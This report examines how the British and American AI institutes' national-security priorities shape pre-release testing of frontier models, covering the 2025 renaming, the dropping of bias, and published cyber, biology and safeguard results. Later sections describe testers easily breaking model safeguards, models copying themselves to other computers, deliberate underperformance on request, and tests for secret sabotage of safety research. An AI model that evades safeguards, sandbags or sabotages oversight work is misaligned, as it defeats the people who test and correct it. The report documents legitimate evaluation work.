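# How the national-security priorities of the British and American AI institutes decide which risks are tested before release

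## What a public tester does and who decides what it examines

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public testers, meaning government bodies that do their own testing of advanced AI models. Both date from the autumn of 2023, and both test some models before release. AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Developers and a few private firms also test models, but a public tester has no product to sell and has access to secret knowledge about weapons and attackers.

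Since 2025 the British and American governments have told their AI institutes to concentrate on national-security threats, especially cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. This leaves unclear who, if anyone, checks a new model for other harms before release.

The models tested are frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, acknowledges that people dispute the term, and its scope also includes systems that do a single task if they could do a lot of harm.

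A risk domain is a type of harm, such as cyber-attack, biological weapons or discrimination, that testers build tests for. Domains matter because no test covers everything a model might do. Testing whether a model can write computer viruses, for example, does not show whether it steers poorer teenagers towards worse-paid careers.

### How a test before release works

A pre-deployment test examines a model before its general release and depends on access from the developer. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes the procedure in some detail.

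The evaluators want the version that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They also want to be able to switch off the model's safeguards (the refusals, filters and other measures that stop it from giving harmful help) and to train the model further themselves. If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, the tester learns that the refusal works, but not what information the model could give to somebody who may later find a way round it. American evaluators work in the same way. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

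The tests have to be ready when the model arrives, because its release may be imminent. AISI therefore designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report beforehand.

Automated question sets are the quickest part of testing. The model answers questions in a field such as microbiology, and a second language model grades the open-ended answers against a marking scheme written by human experts. The institute compares this grader's scores with the experts' scores. In agent tasks, evaluators connect the model to software tools and let it work through many steps on its own. AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. A program can score these exercises by checking whether the model found the data.

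Other methods need people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, either by following the steps of a particular crime or by starting from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money". Uplift studies compare people who have the AI system with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Evaluators also attack the safeguards directly. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that, in work before the British AI summit of November 2023, users broke a language model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods.

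AISI's 2024 plan arranged its testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying or surprising, the institute adds manual work for another one to two weeks, then full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several more weeks. AISI described the tiers as an ideal that it had not yet reached. It also acknowledged that if the automated tests miss a danger, nothing triggers the more intensive testing.

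After testing, the findings go to the developer, which decides whether to release the model, so a bad result does not by itself stop a launch. AISI does not certify any system as safe, guarantee the accuracy of its feedback, or take responsibility for release decisions. The tests can still influence those decisions. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, from December 2025, says AISI's findings have helped companies weigh risks when they deploy a model.

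### What the two governments founded in 2023

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, according to a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The government published the institute's functions and scope on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It gave the institute a very wide remit, promising in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to test AI before and after release for risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

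The founding paper divided this into four areas. Dual-use capabilities covered help with cyber-crime, biology, chemistry, persuasion and disinformation. Societal impacts covered psychological effects, privacy, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination, and the UK government wrote that these harms would need evaluation before and after deployment. The third area was the strength of safeguards. The fourth was loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and that nobody can reliably stop or correct them. The government also argued in the paper that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Bias could be evaluated outside government, and universities and charities were already studying it.

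Nine AI companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their next models before and after release. By February 2024 the British institute had begun testing and still planned to test for societal impacts, according to *AI Safety Institute*, by its chair, Hogarth (2024).

By then the institute had shown how a tester might check a model for discrimination. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers. For a teenager who liked French and History and had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model mostly suggested historian. The AI Safety Institute presented this at the summit as a demonstration, not as robust evaluation research, but it did measure the difference, and a tester could run the same comparison on an unreleased model.

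The American institute was created in the same week. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the job of evaluating the most advanced models, developing standards, and providing places where researchers could test for "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts". The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) emphasized dangerous capabilities and red teaming. On harmful algorithmic discrimination, the institute's role was to write technical guidance for regulators, which would also cover watermarks, transparency and privacy, as PetaPixel's *Vice President Kamala Harris Announces AI Safety Institute* (2023) reported. So the British government named bias as something to test models for, while the American announcements left room for such tests without naming them.

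In April 2024 the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation that is usually not legally binding. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the joint work would cover the "full spectrum of risks", whether to national security or to broader society, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

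Both institutes have since dropped "Safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became CAISI in June 2025. NIST (2025) told its advisers that the commerce secretary announced its reform that month. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI here means the American body under all three names.

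### Four decisions that fix the scope

Suppose a company is about to launch a chatbot that remembers its users, flatters them and answers at any hour. Some lonely users will come to depend on it so heavily that they stop seeing their friends. Four decisions, made by different people, determine whether a public tester would find the problem and whether the public would hear of it.

Ministers in Britain, and the president and commerce secretary in the United States, set the mandate that defines what the institute works on. The British paper of 2023 plainly covers the chatbot's psychological effects. A mandate that names only weapons and cyber-attacks excludes them before anyone has looked at a model, and the institute then has little reason to hire psychologists or develop a test for dependence.

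The institute and the developer then agree on what will be tested. In 2023 the British government could promise only to "seek" access for its new institute, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes CAISI's agreements as voluntary. Our company might agree only to tests for cyber-attack and biology. Or it might provide the model without its memory feature and withhold its trial users' conversations. Either way the institute cannot study dependence, even if its mandate covers it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised the reliance on voluntary testing by May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

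The institute's own staff then choose which models to test and which tests to run on them. AISI wrote in February 2024 that it could not evaluate every released model, so it picked those that seemed most likely to have harmful capabilities, based on the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. A companion chatbot that runs on a modest, older model might never be selected. If it were, staff would still have to weigh users' dependence on it against every other risk. In October 2024 the institute said that, as rules of thumb, it prioritises the risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise, and work that others are not already doing. The first two criteria favour testing for risks from weapons and cyber-attacks.

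The time available before release probably also affects which risks are tested. A hacking exercise takes days, and a program scores it. Users' dependence on a model builds up over weeks of conversation, and to measure it the institute would need volunteers, ethical review and a comparison group. When a company allows only two weeks, the institute will tend to run tests that are ready and quick, regardless of which harms people consider more important.

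The last decision is whether to publish the results. If the institute runs the study and finds strong dependence, it tells the company, which may change the chatbot or launch it as it is. Parents, doctors and regulators learn of the finding only if somebody decides to publish it. AISI planned from the start to publish only "a select portion" of its results, and explained in November 2024 that they often contain sensitive material. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models and had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI has good reason to be discreet when a report could teach someone how to strip a model of its safeguards. That reason is much weaker for a finding about loneliness, which is of little use to an attacker, though a developer may still want it kept confidential.

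In the United States, this decision has moved above the institute. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed accounts that the administration had directed the institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. An assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026, still appeared on the institute's website. By November, the Associated Press was reporting in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the institute had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

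NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, but its announcement did not list them. The lack of a published report on a harm is therefore weak evidence that nobody tested for it. Some of the evidence about what was tested has to come from the government's instructions to its institute and from what the institute tells companies and the public about its methods.

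### When a risk has a public tester

In the rest of this report, a risk domain has a public tester only if a government body tests unreleased models for that risk. Including the risk in the body's mandate is not enough if the body doesn't test for it. Tests by the developer or a private firm don't count, however good they are.

Research on models already in use also differs from testing before release. AISI does a fair amount of it. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists studies of how chatbots persuade people, how they flatter them, and whether they inform or mislead voters. Its trends report of December 2025 covered people's use of AI for emotional support, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such work could well lead a developer to build its next model differently, but it starts when people are already using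 the current one. Enforcement comes later still, when a regulator fines a company or a court awards damages after someone has been harmed. In the invented case, a study might document the dependence a year after launch and a lawsuit might follow, but the first users would already have become dependent.

A domain meets this criterion only if someone in government looks for the harm while the developer can still hold the model back. That may be too strict for some harms, because certain effects show up only when large numbers of people use a system for a long time. In 2023 the UK government expected to do part of its work on societal impacts after release, using usage data and incident reports, so a domain without a public tester may still have capable people working on it. The criterion also doesn't measure thoroughness, since a few days of automated questions meet it as fully as two months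 of red teaming.

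## Britain's decision to rename its institute in February 2025

In 2023 the British government planned for its new institute to examine biased outputs and systemic discrimination as well as weapons and cyber-attacks. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, removed bias from the institute's focus. On 14 February 2025 he told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he repeated the announcement in a written statement to Parliament and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science.

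### What Kyle announced

The UK government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the new name was meant to reflect. They are the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work on these crimes with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of the team's jobs was to find ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

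The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess what frontier models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. The other security partners were the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security.

Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, added a risk that is missing from the press release. He said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". This risk fits the new name less well than the others do, because "security" usually implies an attacker, while "safety" means preventing harm in general (Center for AI Policy, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*,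 2025). Kyle may have dropped bias because it involves no attacker, but loss of control doesn't require one either, and he kept it. He seems to have chosen risks by how bad the worst case could be. By October 2026 the government was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents and considering how to protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

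Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public can download them. Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly. He promised the tests would not be a barrier to selling a model.

Kyle's wording on bias varied. According to the press release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle (2025) wrote much the same to Onwurah. In Munich he said more bluntly that the staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" and "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Kyle (2025) used the softest wording in *AI Security Institute*, his written statement to Parliament, where he said that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" these subjects. An institute whose work doesn't centre on bias could still test for it occasionally, so the exact limits of the mandate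 remained unclear.

Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supported new ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, or checking that systems are trustworthy.

He did not mention privacy or psychological effects, although both were on the government's list in 2023. It was therefore unclear whether the new mandate covered the imagined chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it. Staff who wanted to study it could argue that no minister had told them to stop, but they could no longer cite a recent instruction to do so.

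### A clearer focus on unchanged work

In the same press release, the government wrote that the institute's focus would be "clearer than ever" and Kyle said its work "won't change". Both can be true if the institute had never done much about bias and the government was only now saying so. Kyle took this line with Parliament, describing the security risks as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focussed on security from the start.

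The founding documents don't support this. The UK government wrote in 2023 that both safety and security were in scope, and suggested that the institute might build tools to search training data for bias. The institute then did some work on bias. Besides the study of career advice, which also compared boys with girls, it repeated an earlier academic study of stereotypes in AI-generated pictures. It used the same prompts on a wider range of newer models and took the first 12 images from each. The pictures were better, but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly people who were not white.

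The institute's plans of February 2024, published a year before the renaming and under the previous government, are better evidence for Kyle's account. Societal impacts were still one of four areas for testing before release, but the institute now described that area as how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for, without mentioning bias. It wrote that it would build on its bias studies by concentrating on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people believe. The institute had therefore already made bias a lower priority, without any minister announcing it.

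Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation thought the institute was already narrow before it was renamed. Quoted in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks. She wanted the institute to become a centre for good practice in using AI.

A year later Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute had increasingly concentrated on national security and that the new name reflected this (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He added that the name had probably helped to attract particular kinds of staff. His account was second-hand, since the decision was made before his time. In October 2025 another minister had listed the institute's subjects as including cyber and chemical-biological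 risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, without mentioning societal impacts (Lloyd, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Some work on societal impacts continued. In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute still described its task as understanding the "capabilities and impacts" of advanced AI, and its home page featured a large study of how chatbots persuade people.

"Won't change" therefore fairly described what most of the staff were doing in February 2025, apart from the new criminal misuse team, but it was wrong about the mandate. Before the renaming, a researcher could cite the founding paper to support turning the career-advice study into a proper test. Afterwards, the researcher would have had to explain to a manager why the institute should work on something the minister had just told Parliament was not its focus.

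### The case for specialising in security

The strongest reason for a narrow institute is that some tests require secret knowledge. Suppose a model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium. Most of the steps may be in textbooks, so the danger depends on whether the model supplies the step at which amateurs usually fail. Officials who study real weapons programmes may know which step that is. A university evaluator probably doesn't, and one who does shouldn't publish it. The government made this point in 2023 when it wrote that only governments can run evaluations on national security, and the partnerships with the defence laboratory and the cyber security centre put it into practice.

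The career-advice study used no secret information, and anyone with access to a model could repeat it. AISI has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). If some of them spend a month on bias, they have less time for security work that only government can do. That work was also urgent. Kyle reported in Munich that in 2024 models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined.

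Bias may also be easier to judge where people use a model than in the model itself. The same model might sort job applications for one company and write advertising for another. Only the first company can use it to reject women unfairly, and equality law already applies to that company. In December 2025, a member of Parliament asked about a law against built-in bias in ChatGPT, Grok and Copilot. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that data protection law, equality law and sector-specific rules already covered AI systems. On this view, a regulator that knows about hiring will judge bias there better than a security institute without that knowledge.

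Tests for bias also invite political disagreement, whereas hardly anyone objects to a test for nerve agents. To report that a model is biased, a tester has to decide what an unbiased answer would be. People disagree for political reasons about whether a careers chatbot should ignore the parents' income or may mention that a diplomat's training is easier to afford with family money. They disagree even more about what a chatbot should be allowed to say. Kyle told his audience in Munich that the institute's staff are scientists and not politicians. A Conservative government founded the institute and a Labour government kept it, which might have been harder if the institute had spent its first year ruling on offensive speech.

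The institute also needs good relations with the American government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explained in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the goodwill of mostly American companies because it has no legal power to make them hand over a model. Kyle announced the renaming the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) interpreted the change as alignment with new American priorities. Kyle's own explanation was that the change matched what the public would expect of such an institute.

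If the renaming was meant to protect access to models, it worked only partly. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri relayed. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Its narrow mandate may even have made the request more likely, since a government has more reason to control who sees the results of a cyber test than those of a test for stereotypes. But an institute with a reputation for policing speech might have waited much longer.

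### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected on the day of the renaming. This was awkward for the government because in 2023 it had named the organisation among those whose work the new AI Safety Institute would build on. In *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the UKAuthority journalist Mark Say quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, Michael Birtwistle. Birtwistle accepted that national security is an essential duty and praised quick action against criminal misuse. But he complained that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias after promising to tackle it through the renamed institute, and said it was unclear whether anyone else now had a plan to address it. He also wanted somebody to study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment, and said the narrower focus did not match what the public wants.

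Some of these risks cannot be tested before release. The number of jobs a model eliminates depends on which employers buy it and how they use it, and nobody can measure that in the two weeks before a launch. The government could also reply that many cases of discrimination involve specialised software, such as facial recognition that performs worse on black faces, which an institute for frontier models would not normally test.

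The government's position is weaker on bias in chatbots. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported the development of remedies, not checks on particular models, and by November 2025 Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, was describing it in the past tense. The argument that anyone can test for bias holds only after release. The government itself noted in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. AISI has secret knowledge that matters only for weapons and attackers, but it also has early access to models, which would help in finding almost any harm.

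Birtwistle also warned that ignoring the risks of biased AI could turn the public against the technology, citing scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle wanted people to trust AI and use it more, and he presented security as a way to achieve this. He could argue, probably correctly, that one attack with an AI-designed weapon would destroy more trust than any amount of biased careers advice, but a government can try to prevent both. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said in the same article that security and transparency support each other, though Kyle had just said that he could not discuss some of the institute's results in public.

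### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubted that the security work itself would be good enough. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for its own defence and national security. She warned that such models have security weaknesses and that an enemy might extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She wrote that superficial checks made in the name of security could give these systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

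AISI's misuse tests measure how much a model could help an attacker, whereas Khlaaf was asking whether an army could safely rely on it. A model could refuse every request for malware and still reveal the military documents it was trained on.

AI Now developed the argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper about risk thresholds, the levels of risk a society is willing to accept. Engineers judge nuclear systems against such thresholds, but governments have not agreed on any for AI. Without a threshold, a tester can report that a model has become better at hacking but cannot say that it has failed. In AI Now's summary of the paper, Khlaaf complained that vague claims about capabilities were replacing proven evaluation methods.

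The government can answer the accusation of false certification by pointing out that AISI does not certify any system as safe. But a minister or a general could still treat a model that AISI has tested as one that it has approved.

Khlaaf's demand for distance from industry is harder to meet. In the press release that announced the renaming, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to bring AI into public services. The department that houses the institute was thus promoting the use of a product from a company whose models the institute tests. The government's best defence is that an institute without legal powers must cooperate with companies to see any unreleased models. Parliament could give the institute the power to demand them. In February 2026, seven months before the White House made its request, Narayan said he saw no need to reform the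 institute to improve its access, though he would keep the question under review.

### What would settle the dispute

Whether Britain lost a safeguard in February 2025 depends partly on whether AISI had ever tested an unreleased model for bias. If it had, Kyle ended a check that was protecting people; otherwise he withdrew a promise, which is a smaller loss. The institute presented its two published bias studies as summit demonstrations, not as tests before release. A list of the tests it ran on each model in 2024 would answer the question, but AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential.

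It also matters whether any regulator can examine a model for bias before its release. In February 2026 a parliamentary committee asked three regulators whether any of them could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, both said they could not, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). A body can still examine a model without the power to block it, as AISI does. The Information Commissioner's Office talks to developers early, and companies must consult it about some risky uses of personal data. The equality commission can demand the data behind a system if it finds possibly discriminatory outcomes, but these usually appear only once people are using the system.

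When the committee asked Narayan how Britain manages risks before release, he said that most regulators check compliance afterwards and that AISI examines models earlier. Kyle had told Parliament that other parts of his department dealt with bias. By these accounts, nobody is clearly responsible for checking a new model for bias before its launch.

AISI and the equality commission could still divide the work if the commission could use the weeks in which AISI has a model. The commission could decide which groups to compare and what difference would count as unfair, and AISI's engineers could run the comparison without ruling on bias. The developer would still have to agree to the extra test.

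## What the British institute has tested before and after its renaming

AISI has published no bias tests of unreleased models, either before or after Peter Kyle renamed it in February 2025. Its 2024 results cover nearly the same subjects as its later ones, so the institute had already narrowed its testing by the time it was renamed. Since then, it has mainly tested whether models can aid cyber-attacks, how well their safeguards work and whether people could lose control of them. It has studied AI's effects on society in separate research.

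The published results cover only part of the institute's testing. It had conducted several pre-deployment tests by October 2024, a month before it published its first report on one. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines many of the results into trends and does not compare particular models. The table lists the main tests of particular models that the institute, NIST or the developers have made public.

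| Published | Model | What AISI tested | Access before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five models under code names | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomous tasks, safeguards | No |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | Cyber, biology, software and AI development | Yes |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Safeguards | Yes |
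| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | Sabotage of safety research | Yes, for Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | Yes |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber, safeguards against cyber misuse | Probably |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | No |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks, sabotage of safety research | Yes |

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes o1 and the GPT models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are Chinese models that anyone can download. The entry for GPT-5.5 is "probably" because OpenAI described AISI's safeguard tests in the model's system card, the safety document that developers usually publish at launch.

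### The tests of 2024

In February 2024, UK AISI's plan for testing before release still included societal impacts, and the institute described its first major project as the "sociotechnical evaluation" of frontier systems. But a round of tests it ran on publicly available models in April covered only cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

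UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) reports results for five models, which it calls Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. For the cyber tests, AISI used 83 public capture-the-flag challenges written for high-school students and 12 for university students. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges but made little progress on the university ones. AISI also wrote ten private challenges, in case the models had seen the public solutions during training. Scores on these were similar, so the models were probably not just remembering answers.

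The chemistry and biology test had more than 600 private questions. Human experts answered some of them with web access and up to an hour for each, and most of the models did about as well as the experts. The language model that graded the answers rarely accepted one that a human expert had marked wrong, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. Agreement between the grader and humans was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.8 between humans.

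AISI also gave three of the models software tasks to complete on their own. Two of them completed 20 to 40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, but none of those that could take more than four hours. AISI tested safeguards by asking four models harmful questions, with and without simple attacks meant to get past their refusals. The most compliant model answered 28% of AISI's private questions without an attack, while every model answered almost every question at least once in five attempts when attacked.

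The safeguard test came closest to the harms the government listed under societal impacts, since developers also train models to refuse toxic requests. But the test measures what users can get by asking for something harmful. The teenagers in AISI's career-advice study asked an innocent question, and a model that refuses every harmful request could still have steered the poorer teenagers away from diplomacy. AISI acknowledged in the same post that studying how AI directly affects its users was also important, and said it had research under way.

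AISI tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to Anthropic's model card, which the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes. The post's author suspected that AISI had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. The quoted passage doesn't name the domains AISI tested.

Much more is known about the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the British and American institutes tested it separately during a limited period of access and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch. To judge what was new, they compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. It solved 36% of AISI's "apprentice" cyber challenges, against 29% for the best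 of the others. On AISI's software tasks, it scored 66%, about the same as the best of the others at 64%. Both institutes got past its safeguards easily. AISI withheld its biology findings, while the American institute reported that the model performed well below human experts on most of its biology question sets.

The joint test of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, covered cyber, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. o1 solved 36% of AISI's apprentice challenges, against 46% for the best comparison model. On the American institute's 40 public challenges, o1 scored higher, 45% against 35%, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. A model's rank can therefore depend on which institute's challenges it is given. The version the institutes received also had trouble using software tools, so the evaluators adapted their own systems to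 help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better at using tools might score higher. AISI again withheld its biology findings.

Neither joint test included societal impacts. Lack of time may be part of the reason, since NIST called both sets of findings preliminary and said more time and resources could have widened their scope. AISI may have tried a bias test on an unreleased model without publishing it, but three published rounds in a row left societal impacts out, beginning about ten months before the renaming. On its website in February 2025, UK AISI described its evaluations as covering cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards. It mentioned societal resilience, its name for work on how AI in ordinary use affects people and institutions, separately as research. Kyle's statement that the work "won't change" was accurate about these tests.

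The joint tests also weaken the argument that bias is too contested to test for. The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards even though, as they acknowledged in their report, what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and differs between Britain and the United States.

### Cyber tests after the renaming

Most of AISI's later published results for particular models concern cyber-attack. In April 2026, AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. AISI tested the model on challenges at several levels of difficulty. No model had completed any of the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

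A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many steps across several computers. AISI therefore also uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

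Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before those systems, so the test was not a good measure of its ability to attack them.

These ranges are easier than many real targets because nobody defends them and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

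AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A pre-release test therefore applies only to the version the evaluators received, and the developer may improve the model within weeks.

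Because AISI has run cyber tests since 2023, it can also measure how quickly models are improving. For each model, it estimates how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. To compare old models with new ones, it limited each model to the same amount of text per task. It then fitted a curve to the results of the best model at each date.

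In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of these tasks doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Length grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year under the earlier estimate and about 5.9 under the later one. Leaving out any single model kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results on software tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

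Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend predicted, but AISI could not tell by how much because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI has since been developing harder tests with active defenders.

AISI has published no comparable series for bias. If it had repeated its career-advice study on each new model, using the same invented teenagers, readers could have seen whether the gap between the advice given to richer and poorer teenagers was shrinking.

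In July 2026 UK AISI published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both already released. It reported that the two models performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. That month it also published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

AISI publishes much less about particular models in biology, although biological weapons are central to its mandate. The trends report gives only a combined finding for unnamed frontier models, which is that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus with the models than with the internet alone. Biology is therefore under-represented in the table.

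Safeguard testing has become more intensive since 2024. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that, before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, AISI and CAISI each evaluated several versions of a filter system that blocks attempts to get round the models' refusals. Both Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Safeguards have improved, perhaps partly because of this work. In the trends report, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of request, the harder one took 40 times as much expert effort to break. It still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

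### Tests for loss of control

Kyle had left loss of control in the institute's mandate, and its staff kept working on the problem. In March 2025, less than a month after the renaming, UK AISI published its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". In May it published a research agenda setting out its priorities and the risks it considered most important as AI improves.

Some of this testing measures abilities that a model would need to escape human control. In simplified tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the trends report. Models could also sometimes deliberately underperform in a test when AISI told them to. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to do either spontaneously.

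An alignment test examines what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. In November 2025 AISI published tests of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, where some of its tasks would help people control future models. AISI tested whether the models would secretly sabotage those tasks.

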